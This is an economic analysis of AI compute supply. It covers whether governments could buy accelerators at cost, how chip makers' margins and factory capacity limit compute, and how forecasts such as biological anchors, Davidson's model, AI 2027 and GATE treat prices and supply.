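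The idea of buying chips at cost comes up in discussions of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors forecast. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy, then estimated when someone could afford it. The forecast caps spending on a training run at 1% of the largest country's GDP.

Some readers object that a determined government could get far more compute for that money. Nvidia charged about $33,000 for an H100, but the chip is similar in size to the one in its RTX 4090 gaming card, so they suggest Nvidia could break even at $1,500. At that price, the government would get 22 times as much compute per dollar, a gain that would otherwise take about nine years if price-performance doubled every two years.

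The argument has three premises:

1. An accelerator costs a small fraction of its price to make.
2. A government could buy it at roughly that cost.
3. Factories could supply as many chips as the government could then afford.

### How big is the possible discount?

Accelerators sell for far more than they cost to make, but 22-fold is much too high. Gaming cards lack the HBM and CoWoS packaging that accelerators use, and the memory on an H100 alone costs about $1,200. An H100 sells for at least 6.7 times its production cost and a B200 for about 5.5 times, according to the earlier estimates.

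The government would also need servers, buildings and power equipment, so buying B200s at cost would give it only about 1.7 times as much compute.

### Could a government pay cost price?

There is little sign that governments get a discount on GPUs. Nishball and colleagues report that Nvidia charges governments about the same as cloud companies. In May, Hoodline (2026) reported that the White House had approved $9 billion for Nvidia chips. Officials said the real bottleneck was scarce chips and the long time it takes to build power and cooling.

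The US government could pressure Nvidia, an American company. It has less power over TSMC in Taiwan and over SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Nvidia can't deliver more chips without them.

China has tried having domestic companies make the chips instead. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Only about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. Export controls keep EUV tools and most foreign HBM out of the country, and avoiding Nvidia's margin doesn't change that.

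### The same chips at half the price

The third premise is the weakest. Suppose factories can make 1 million accelerators a year at a cost of $10,000 each, and buyers have $40 billion to spend:

| | Price of $40,000 | Price of $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Markup ratio | 4 | 2 |
| Accelerators buyers can afford | 1 million | 2 million |
| Accelerators factories can make | 1 million | 1 million |
| Buyers' total bill | $40 billion | $20 billion |
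| Seller's gross profit | $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Money buyers have left | $0 | $20 billion |

Halving the price doubles compute per dollar, but the industry still gets 1 million accelerators because the factories can't make more. The only change is that buyers keep $20 billion that would have gone to the seller. Multiplying the original budget by the new compute per dollar would wrongly predict 2 million accelerators.

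A single buyer can still gain from lower margins. A government with $1 billion can buy 25,000 accelerators at $40,000 each. If it pays only the $10,000 manufacturing cost and the seller serves it first, it gets 100,000, and other buyers together get 75,000 fewer.

Most of this advantage comes from being served first. The government could get all 100,000 accelerators for $4 billion with priority alone, while with the discount alone it might still get only 25,000 and have $750 million left over.

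IFP, a US think tank, raises a similar point about letting Nvidia sell its B30A chip to China. If supply can't expand, sales to Chinese buyers leave fewer chips for customers in the US and elsewhere.

The government's budget in the original argument is also too large for it to rely on taking other buyers' chips. That budget, one per cent of US GDP, is about $300 billion. Nvidia's sales outside its Edge Computing segment were running at about $430 billion a year in the quarter to October 2026, so the government could already buy about 70% of that output at full price. At a quarter of the price, it could afford nearly three times that output, but taking every chip would give it only 43% more than it could buy at full price.

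### When lower margins do add compute

If factories have spare capacity, a lower price can increase production immediately. Suppose the factories in the example could make 1.5 million accelerators. At $40,000 each, buyers can afford only 1 million, so a third of the capacity stays idle. At $20,000, they buy all 1.5 million and get 50% more compute.

The seller's gross profit would fall from $30 billion to $15 billion, so it has no reason to cut the price unless a competitor or a government forces it to. In this situation, high margins do reduce how much compute buyers get. The unsold servers reported in November 2026 may be an early sign of spare capacity. However, they were already built, so lower rents would be enough to bring them into use.

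Over several years, lower margins could also lead suppliers to build more. At a markup ratio of 4, $10 billion of the $40 billion that buyers spend reaches the companies that make the parts. If competition between chip designers pushes the ratio down to 2 and buyers still spend $40 billion, the designers have $20 billion to spend on wafers, packaging and memory. They will bid up the price of whatever is scarce, which gives its suppliers more reason to build capacity.

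For the suppliers, this is much like AI spending doubling. By the earlier estimates, it would add about 5–20% to compute in the first year and 25–50% by the third. If buyers kept the savings instead, suppliers would still receive $10 billion and would have no new reason to expand.

Nvidia's margin can also fall because memory makers charge it more. That gives memory makers more money and more reason to add capacity, but it doesn't make chips cheaper for buyers.

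### In-house chips still need a supplier

Google and Amazon avoid Nvidia's margin by designing their own accelerators, but their design partners charge a margin too. Google's partner is Broadcom, and Amazon's include Marvell and Alchip.

StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of Broadcom's September 2026 earnings call, gives a gross margin of about 76% for the company's chip business. This looks like a mistake, because the same call gives an operating margin of 61% and operating expenses of 6% of revenue, which add up to a gross margin of 67%. That is a markup ratio of 3, compared with Nvidia's 4.

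The markup ratio for TPUs is probably lower. Broadcom said that custom accelerators, which contain increasing amounts of memory, are reducing its overall margin. Its forecast for the next quarter implies a gross margin of roughly 60% on the extra chip revenue, nearly all of which comes from AI. A 60% margin would mean a markup ratio of about 2.5.

Google's total saving is large but much smaller than the gap in chip prices suggests. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) estimate in *TPUv7* that owning and running a TPUv7 costs Google about 44% less than an Nvidia GB200. The TPU is about 10% slower at peak speed, so Google gets about 1.6 times as much compute per dollar. Outside customers also pay Google's margin, so they save up to 30% compared with a GB200 and get up to 1.3 times as much compute per dollar.

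Later tests support the estimate of Google's margin. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* compares how much text a TPUv7 and a B200 produce per dollar. The TPU produces 77% more at Google's own cost of about $1.03 per chip-hour, and 50% more at the price outside customers pay. This implies that outside customers pay about 17% more than Google does.

Few companies can rely on their own chips as Google does. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs, while Meta and Microsoft had made far fewer chips of their own. Smaller cloud providers can install Google's TPUs, but Patel and colleagues note that Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave and several others, which gives them a reason to avoid them.

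### In-house chips use the same parts

TPUs have become a large alternative to Nvidia's chips. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You, 2026) estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That is more than all the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

Most of those TPUs probably replaced other accelerators instead of adding to the total. They need the same advanced wafers, HBM and CoWoS packaging as Nvidia's chips. If Google had ordered fewer, TSMC and the memory makers could have sold much of that capacity to other chip designers.

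When memory is the limit, total compute depends on which chips it goes into:

| Chip | HBM per chip | H100e per chip | HBM per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 2.53 | 114 GB |
| Google TPUv7 | 192 GB | 2.33 | 82 GB |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | 2.53 | 76 GB |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | About 8.9 | About 33 GB |

A gigabyte of HBM supports 38% more peak computing power in Google's TPUv7 than in Nvidia's B300, but only about 40% as much as in Nvidia's Rubin. Moving memory from Nvidia to Google could therefore raise total compute if it came from B300s, or lower it if it came from Rubins, regardless of the chips' margins. The comparison is rough because Rubin uses a newer type of HBM, and extra memory can help a chip run large models.

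Buyers with their own chips can't always avoid Nvidia's margin. According to Patel, a shortage of TPUs forced Google to keep buying Nvidia GPUs at that margin, even though TPUs, which Google designs itself, were much cheaper.

Broadcom has the same problem. It told investors in September that it had secured enough supply for about $115 billion of AI revenue in its 2027 financial year, twice the 2026 figure, and that demand was higher still.

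In-house chips would add more to total compute if they were made in factories that Nvidia doesn't use. Shilov (2026), in *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*, reports an analyst's view that Google may need Intel's factories to reach that volume. Chips made there would come on top of TSMC's output, if Google could also get enough memory for them.

### How much could competition add?

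If chips are available, a fall in Nvidia's markup ratio from 4 to 2 doubles the number a buyer can get for the same money. Spread over five years, that adds about 15% a year to compute per dollar. The gain for a complete data centre is smaller, because servers make up only about 60% of its cost:

| Markup ratio falls from 4 to | Servers per dollar | Yearly gain over five years | Complete data centres per dollar | Yearly gain over five years |
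|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ×1.33 | 6% | ×1.18 | 3% |
| 2 | ×2.00 | 15% | ×1.43 | 7% |
| 1 (at cost) | ×4.00 | 32% | ×1.82 | 13% |

The table assumes that Nvidia supplies the whole server and that its manufacturing costs don't change.

Better chips already raise compute per dollar by about 30% a year. An extra 15% a year from falling markups would bring that to about 50%, but growth would return to 30% after five years. By then, lower markups would have about doubled the compute each dollar buys, a modest gain in a market where, according to Epoch AI, the computing power of new chips doubles every nine months.

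So far, competition has not visibly reduced Nvidia's markup. Its gross margin was still close to 75% in the quarter when Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled. Patel and colleagues argue that Nvidia prefers to invest in important customers rather than cut prices, because a lower margin would alarm its shareholders. They estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips this way before it had installed any TPUs. The true discount is probably smaller, since Nvidia gets shares in return for its investment.

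Nvidia has also responded by improving its software. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that a TPUv7 beat Nvidia's GB300 on performance per dollar in a test of one AI model. Nvidia then put engineers and AI agents to work on its software, but its first new result was still well behind. Shan and colleagues think Nvidia could regain a slight lead if its chips use 4-bit numbers, which can make a model less accurate. Better software gets more work out of existing chips, so this competition helps buyers even when factories are full.

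### What the margins pay for

High margins might also increase the supply of compute by paying for new designs and for large orders that persuade suppliers to expand. Nvidia's accounts show how much of its margin these purposes need. The table uses its quarter to October 2026 and assumes that it sells the same products at lower prices:

| Markup ratio | Revenue | Gross profit | Left after operating expenses |
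|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | $116 billion | $87 billion | $77 billion |
| 2.0 | $58 billion | $29 billion | $20 billion |
| 1.3 | $38 billion | $9 billion | About $0 |
| 1.0 | $29 billion | $0 | –$9 billion |

Nvidia could halve its prices and still cover its research and overheads three times over. Development costs are a good reason to charge more than chips cost to make, but they do little to justify a 75% margin.

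The argument about orders is stronger. A less profitable Nvidia would probably promise suppliers less, and they would build less. Patel says Nvidia had about $90 billion of long-term contracts with suppliers in March 2026. At the October quarter's profit, Nvidia could cover that in about three and a half months, but at a markup ratio of 2 it would need more than a year.

Other companies could take on some of that risk, for example by paying suppliers in advance. Broadcom has also secured large amounts of supply while charging a lower markup than Nvidia. It plans to open a factory in Singapore to ease a shortage of substrates, the boards that chip packages sit on. But little of its profit goes directly into capacity. In the quarter to August 2026, it spent $0.5 billion on capex and had $13.7 billion of free cash flow left.

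A government that forced Nvidia to sell at cost would have to take over funding the company's research and overheads, at about $37 billion a year, and guaranteeing orders to Nvidia's suppliers.

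## What do compute forecasts assume about prices and supply?

Most well-known forecasts of AI compute don't account for extra demand raising chip prices. Some convert a spending trend into compute using a price that falls on a preset schedule. Others estimate how many chips factories could make and hardly use prices.

Five models cover the main approaches. The first was the 2020 biological anchors forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. In 2023 the foundation published Tom Davidson's model of how quickly AI could go from automating a fifth of office-type work to automating all of it. In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether training runs could keep growing until 2030. Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) supplies the chip numbers for AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The fifth is GATE.

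| Forecast | How it gets from money to chips | Does demand raise the price? | Does output have a cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Spending × a trend in compute per dollar | No | No |
| Davidson | Spending × compute per dollar, which depends on research | No | Only indirectly, through slow growth in world spending on chips |
| Epoch AI's 2024 study | Counts the chips that factories could make | No | Yes |
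| AI 2027 | Counts the chips that factories could make | No | Yes |
| GATE | Spending × compute per dollar, minus a penalty for fast growth | Yes | Only a very distant one, set by heat |

### Forecasts that start with money

Cotra multiplies compute per dollar, spending on one training run, and an allowance for better training methods. Each grows at a steady rate and then levels off. Compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years at first and is a million times higher by 2100. In the forecast, the number of chips ordered does not affect their price.

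*Transformative AI and Compute* lists the improvements that Cotra thought could raise compute per dollar 144-fold in about 20 years:

- ×3 from more efficient transistors
- ×6 from chips designed for deep learning
- ×2 from spreading research costs over designs that stay in use for longer
- ×2 from lower sale prices once progress slows
- ×2 from economies of scale and specialisation

The third and fourth items lower chip prices relative to manufacturing costs. Without them, the gain would be 36-fold, and compute per dollar would double every 3.9 years instead of every 2.8. Cotra's price trend therefore already assumes that chip sellers' markups will shrink.

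Cotra's 2020 announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, called the quantitative estimates "very much in flux", and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra spent relatively little time on price-performance. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* compares Cotra's inputs with those of forecasters in a tournament on existential risk, and finds that much of the difference in the model's results comes from disagreement about how fast compute gets cheaper.

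Davidson's model also multiplies money by compute per dollar, but it splits the money into world spending on computing and the fraction that goes to the largest training run. The model assumes that world spending grows 26% a year, doubling about every three years. Davidson based that rate on the chip industry's revenue, the time it takes to build a fab, and how fast countries have increased munitions production in wartime. This evidence is mostly about factories, so the spending trend works as a rough supply limit expressed in dollars.

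The fraction can rise much faster, roughly tripling each year once investors recognise AI's potential, until it reaches a cap. Davidson also gives this as a continuous growth rate of 72%, which is only a doubling each year. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research leads to roughly five doublings of compute per dollar. Davidson assumes that ordering more chips doesn't make them more expensive.

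Splitting the money this way separates a developer's growth from the industry's. Once the largest run can't take a bigger share of world spending, its compute grows only as fast as the world's. World spending would then grow 26% a year and compute per dollar would initially grow about as fast, so compute would grow 1.6-fold a year. That is close to the 1.7-fold estimated earlier for the period after AI has taken the wafers that other products use. Davidson expects hardware research to speed up later, so growth in the model wouldn't stay at 1.6-fold.

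### How the money-based forecasts did

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), from the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes John Crox's comparison of these forecasts with Epoch AI's data up to 2025. Cotra and Davidson were both fairly close on spending and compute per dollar. Their large error was underestimating improvements in training methods, which made compute about three times as effective each year rather than the 1.3 times they forecast.

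| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | ×2.8 | ×3.6 |
| Better training methods | ×1.3 | ×3.0 |
| Both together | ×3.6 | ×10.7 |

The 2.8 is the combined figure divided by 1.3. Part of the gap between 2.8 and 3.6 comes from training runs getting longer, which neither forecast included.

Ignoring supply limits did little harm over this period, but this was an easy test because, until 2025, AI companies used a small share of the world's advanced wafers and could take more from makers of phones and PCs. A forecast that treats chips as unlimited can be accurate for years while there are other buyers to outbid, and then fail once few are left.

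Davidson's estimate of 26% growth in world spending looks too low so far, since spending on AI chips tripled in 2024 and rose 1.6-fold in 2025. This counts less against the model if the world total should include ordinary processors, because much of the rise was then a shift from other chips to AI chips, which the model would treat as a rising fraction of the total rather than growth in it.

### Forecasts that start with factories

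A forecaster can avoid prices altogether by starting from what factories produce:

**training compute = speed per unit of chip area × chip area in use × share used for the run × training time × utilisation**

In the forecast for AI 2027, Dean expects chip speed per unit of area to rise 1.35-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's historical trend, and the chip area that factories produce to rise 1.65-fold a year. Together, these increases would make the world's AI compute grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

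The forecast's figure of 1.65 comes from its assumptions about packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC had announced plans to expand CoWoS packaging 1.6-fold a year, and SK Hynix expected demand for HBM to grow at the same rate. Dean thought both companies would double their output each year. But newer chips need more difficult packaging and taller stacks of memory, so the forecast divides the growth factor of 2 by 1.2.

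The forecast also projects that the total cost of owning an H100e will fall from $25,000 in 2025 to $20,000 in 2026 and $15,000 in 2027, but its chip numbers don't depend on this cost. If buyers had twice as much money in 2027, the forecast would still show 60 million H100e of new chips that year.

So far, compute has grown faster than Dean expected:

| | AI 2027 forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
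| All AI chips by the end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million H100e sold |
| Growth in new compute, 2025 | ×2.2 | ×2.7 |
| Growth in total compute, 2026 | ×2.2 | ×2.6 |

In the last outcome, the stock of compute grows through 2026 at the annual rate that Epoch AI reported in November 2026. It would rise from 20 million H100e to about 52 million by the end of the year. Dean forecast 40 million, so the industry would be about four months ahead of that forecast. It would then need to grow only 1.9-fold in 2027 to reach 100 million.

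Most of the forecast's error for 2025 came from underestimating production. A B200 is only 27% faster per logic die than an H100, a smaller gain than the forecast assumed, so production of logic dies must have roughly doubled for new compute to grow 2.7-fold. Dean correctly expected suppliers to beat their announced plans, but lowered the production forecast too much to account for the difficulty of making newer chips.

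The forecast was less accurate about logic wafers. Dean thought they were very unlikely to limit AI chips before 2028, because accelerators had used at most 3% of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm wafers in 2023 and would need no more than about 40% by 2027. By July 2026, TSMC was reporting a very large gap between demand and supply. The 40% figure combines the two processes, so it doesn't show how much of AI's demand is moving to 3 nm.

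Dean expects limited wafer supply to slow the growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. Multiplying this by 1.35 to account for better chips gives compute growth of about 1.7-fold a year, the same as the earlier estimate. The two estimates share some assumptions, such as steady progress in chip design, so their agreement isn't fully independent evidence.

The price forecast has been the least accurate. Dean expected costs to fall by a fifth between 2025 and 2026, but H100 rental prices rose by more than 70% between October 2025 and late November 2026. Rental prices are only a rough guide to the cost of owning a new chip. The error did not affect the compute forecast, because Dean based the number of chips on factory production. A forecast based on spending would have predicted too much compute per dollar if it had made the same error.

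### Checking a trend against supply

Epoch AI's 2024 study, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, also counts chips, but it estimates what is possible rather than what is most likely. It estimates how large a training run each of four constraints would allow in 2030: power, chips, training data, and the delays as chips wait for each other. The smallest of the four estimates is the overall limit. Chips alone would allow a run of about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, using about 100 million H100e, but power would limit it to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The estimate for chips ranges from 20 million to 400 million H100e.

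The study correctly identified packaging and HBM as the parts of chip production to watch, and each has since been the main limit. It is too early to judge the 2030 numbers, in which prices play almost no role. The study examines whether the chips could be made, so it can't show whether a developer would pay twice as much as expected to get them.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* extrapolates past trends and then makes a similar check on whether they can continue. If they do, the leading system in June 2030 will contain 2 million AI chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts. According to the paper, chipmakers can probably supply the chips and investors the money, but finding that much power in one place would be far harder.

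Two million chips is a manageable number, since Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. The $200 billion figure is less certain because it assumes that hardware costs follow their usual trend, even though several companies will probably want similar systems at the same time. If scarcity made the hardware 50% more expensive, the same system would cost $300 billion.

### GATE's penalty for growing quickly

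GATE is the only one of the five models in which buyers who want compute sooner pay more for it. The paper says that small buyers face a roughly constant price, but that costs rise sharply for the world as a whole because the supply chain is hard to expand. It calls supply "likely highly inelastic".

*GATE* expresses this as an adjustment cost, an extra charge that depends on how fast the stock of compute grows:

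**I_Q = Q ÷ (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × I_q × H ÷ Q)^χ − 1]**

- **I_Q** is the total amount spent on compute in a year.
- **I_q** is what the same compute would have cost at the basic price, with no hurry.
- **Q** is the compute that already exists, in FLOP per year.
- **H** is the FLOP per year that one dollar of hardware provides at the basic price.
- **a** is the adjustment timescale, two years by default. A larger value makes the same growth more expensive. Epoch AI based it on a study of 635 fab projects, which found that fabs take 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production.
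- **χ** (the Greek letter chi) sets how steeply costs rise with growth. The default is 4. A value of 1 would remove the penalty.

I_q × H is the amount of new compute, so I_q × H ÷ Q is new compute as a share of the existing stock. Call this share g. Dividing total spending by spending at the basic price gives the average penalty, [(1 + a × g)^χ − 1] ÷ (χ × a × g). The cost of the last unit is (1 + a × g)^(χ − 1) times the basic price. With the default settings:

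| New compute as a share of the existing stock (g) | Average cost, compared with the basic price | Cost of the last unit, compared with the basic price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | ×1.3 | ×1.7 |
| 50% | ×3.8 | ×8 |
| 100% | ×10 | ×27 |
| 150% | ×21 | ×64 |

Suppose buyers in GATE spend enough in a year to add 100% to the stock of compute. If they spent twice as much, they would add 128%, which is 28% more new compute. That corresponds to a supply elasticity of about 0.55, a little higher than the 0.1 to 0.4 estimated earlier for the first year and within the range for the third. GATE's response to extra spending is therefore reasonable, even though its defaults are partly guesses.

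In its example of the penalty, the paper seems to swap the share of money lost with the share that buys compute. The example assumes an adjustment timescale of one year, an exponent of 2, and buyers who spend as much in a year as the whole existing stock is worth. The paper says these buyers lose about 70% of their money to adjustment costs, but by the equation they lose about 27% and the other 73% turns into compute. With the default settings, they would lose 63%.

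### Why GATE still recommends $25 trillion

Despite these steep costs, the best policy in GATE's default run is to invest about $25 trillion in AI immediately, more than a fifth of the world's annual output.

The penalty reduces what this money buys. GATE starts with about 10²⁸ FLOP per year of AI compute and a basic price of one dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP per year, so the starting stock is worth about $10 billion. By the equation, the default initial spending of $200 billion a year would add 128% to that stock, while spending $25 trillion a year would add about 545%. The second budget is 125 times as large but buys only about 4.3 times as much compute.

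Such a poor exchange is still worthwhile in the model because AI is expected to automate most human work, which would be worth far more than $25 trillion. The model also calculates the choices of an ideal planner who wants to maximise people's consumption over time. The planner doesn't have to persuade lenders or worry about competitors, and in the basic version knows how AI will turn out. Epoch AI warns that GATE's results depend on the model's assumptions and aren't Epoch AI's own forecasts. It calls the quantitative predictions "substantially more uncertain and unreliable" than the general patterns.

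Actual investment has been far smaller, at about $600 billion in 2026 for the four largest spenders. This gap makes GATE's default run a poor guide to future spending, but it doesn't refute GATE, which calculates what a planner should do.

The equation also lets a planner who pays enough add any amount of compute within the year, which Google couldn't do when it needed more TPUs. GATE's only firm limit comes from the heat that computers would release into the environment, which by default caps compute at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP per year. That is about 300 million times what all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could perform in a year.

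The planner's view also affects where the money goes. In GATE, adjustment costs use up resources that people could have consumed. In the chip market, much of the extra money becomes profit for companies such as Micron and Nvidia, whose shareholders can spend it on something else. Scarcity may therefore use up fewer of society's resources than it does in GATE, even if AI developers pay just as much.

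### What a price-performance trend measures

Forecasts that start with money usually take compute per dollar from the prices that buyers paid. Those prices include the seller's margin:

**compute per dollar = compute per dollar of cost × (1 − gross margin)**

Compute per dollar of the seller's cost rises when engineers design faster chips or make them more cheaply. Compute per dollar of purchase price also depends on the seller's markup, so a trend in purchase prices combines these technical improvements with changes in markup.

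Suppose a new chip costs as much to make as the old one and is 3.2 times as fast, but the seller raises its gross margin from 60% to 75%:

| | Old chip | New chip |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 1 H100e | 3.2 H100e |
| Manufacturing cost | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Gross margin | 60% | 75% |
| Price | $25,000 | $40,000 |
| Compute per $1 million of manufacturing cost | 100 H100e | 320 H100e |
| Compute per $1 million at the market price | 40 H100e | 80 H100e |

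Buyers see compute per dollar double. The higher margin hides the remaining factor of 1.6, which is 0.40 divided by 0.25.

If the margin took four years to rise to 75%, price-performance grew 19% a year while chip performance per dollar of production cost grew 34% a year. A forecaster who extends the 19% is assuming, probably unintentionally, that margins will keep rising. Every four years, prices would have to rise by another factor of 1.6 relative to production cost, which would take the margin to 84% and then 90%. If the margin stays at 75% instead, price-performance will start growing at 34% a year.

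Margins matter much less over long periods. Davidson's estimate that hardware research brings about five doublings for each doubling of spending is based on GPU data from 2006 to 2022. At one doubling every 2.5 years, compute per dollar would double 6.4 times in that period. A margin increase from 60% to 75% raises prices by a factor of 1.6 at a given production cost, which would have offset another 0.7 doublings, or about a tenth of the total. Over two years, chips usually improve by about 1.7 times, so the same margin increase would cancel nearly all of the progress.

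Cost isn't a pure measure of technology either, because it includes suppliers' margins. If higher memory prices raise Nvidia's direct costs by 13%, as its margin forecast implies, and Nvidia keeps its own prices the same, compute per dollar of cost falls by about 12%, while cost as a share of price (one minus the margin) rises by 13%. The two effects cancel out, so a price-performance series would show no change.

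A change in who buys the chips can also change the industry's average spending per H100e. Dean estimates that Google spent about $22,000 on servers for each H100e it added in 2024, while Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI spent $36,000 to $39,000. If Google's share of purchases rises, the industry gets more compute per dollar even if chips don't improve.

Forecasters could avoid some of these problems by tracking costs and margins separately. Epoch AI already does something close to this for Google's TPUs. Doing the same for each generation of Nvidia chips would show how much of the past trend came from engineering.

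### Counting the markup twice

Once forecasters know about the markup, they can easily correct for it when the numbers already include it.

The simplest mistake is to count the seller's margin twice, by deducting it from a budget and then dividing by a market price that already includes it. A developer with $40 billion can buy 1 million accelerators at $40,000 each. If the seller's margin is 75%, making them costs only $10 billion, but the developer still gets 1 million. Dividing the $10 billion by $40,000 gives 250,000, which is too low.

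Cotra's list of future improvements, which gives the 144-fold gain, already includes a factor of 2 for lower sale prices and another for spreading research costs. Applying a further fourfold discount on the argument that a government could buy chips at cost would therefore count much of the same saving twice.

GATE may also count part of the cost of rapid growth twice. Its basic price comes from what buyers paid for an H100 when demand was growing quickly and Nvidia's margin was already high. The model then adds a penalty for rapid growth. Under the default settings, doubling the stock of compute in a year costs ten times the basic price. In 2025 buyers more than doubled the world's stock, yet they paid less per H100e than GATE's basic price. GATE's low starting stock partly offsets this, because it is only about a tenth of existing estimates of the world's compute.

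The same problem can appear when a forecaster combines the two approaches. If factory output already limits the forecast, it would be a mistake to reduce the forecast again because chips are expensive.

### A four-year projection

The choice of approach makes a noticeable difference over four years. The projection below compares the new compute that buyers get each year with what they got in 2026. All the inputs are illustrative:

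- The money-based version assumes that spending grows 1.7-fold a year and price-performance 1.3-fold, roughly their recent trends.
- The factory-based version assumes that supply triples in 2027, as in the most optimistic of the earlier estimates, and then grows 1.7-fold a year.

| Year | Money-based | Factory-based | Money-based, all prices halved | Factory-based, all prices halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
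| 2026 | ×1.0 | ×1.0 | – | – |
| 2027 | ×2.2 | ×3.0 | ×4.4 | ×3.0 |
| 2028 | ×4.9 | ×5.1 | ×9.8 | ×5.1 |
| 2029 | ×10.8 | ×8.7 | ×21.6 | ×8.7 |
| 2030 | ×23.9 | ×14.7 | ×47.7 | ×14.7 |

By 2030, the money-based version gives 1.6 times as much compute as the other version. New compute has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the lower one would take about six more months to reach the same amount. If growth has slowed to 1.7-fold a year by then, it would take about eleven months.

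Halving every price from 2027 onwards doubles the money-based projection, which equals nine months of growth at the recent rate, but doesn't change the factory-based one. The two projections then differ by a factor of 3.2, or about 15 months of growth. Much of the dispute about markups therefore depends on which kind of forecast people have in mind.

Factories would limit compute only from 2029. In 2027 and 2028, they could make more than buyers could afford at trend prices, so prices would fall faster than usual or some capacity would stand idle. Taking the smaller of supply and affordable compute each year gives 2.2, 4.9, 8.7 and 14.7 times the 2026 level for 2027 through 2030. The early surplus depends on supply tripling in 2027, which may be too optimistic. The earlier estimates of 2.4-fold growth in 2027, 2.0-fold in 2028 and 1.7-fold a year afterwards give 13.9 times the 2026 level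 by 2030 and almost no surplus.

If buyers spend their whole budgets and take everything the factories make, the price of compute has to adjust to match spending to supply. In the factory-based version, compute per dollar would rise 1.76-fold in 2027 and then stop rising, because spending and supply would both grow 1.7-fold a year. Chips would keep improving, but the benefit would go to sellers. By 2030 a unit of compute would cost 1.6 times its trend price. If chip designers collected all of the excess over the trend price and their costs followed the trend, a gross margin of 75% would rise to about 85%.

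Supply growth after 2027 is the most important input. The money-based and factory-based projections agree if supply grows 2.0-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold. If it grows only 1.5-fold, the factory-based result falls to about ×10 and the gap grows to eleven months at the recent rate. Spending may not keep growing 1.7-fold a year either. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors may slow down as projects take longer to build. If spending grows 1.4-fold a year, the money-based projection gives only ×11, and buyers' budgets would limit compute more than factories would.
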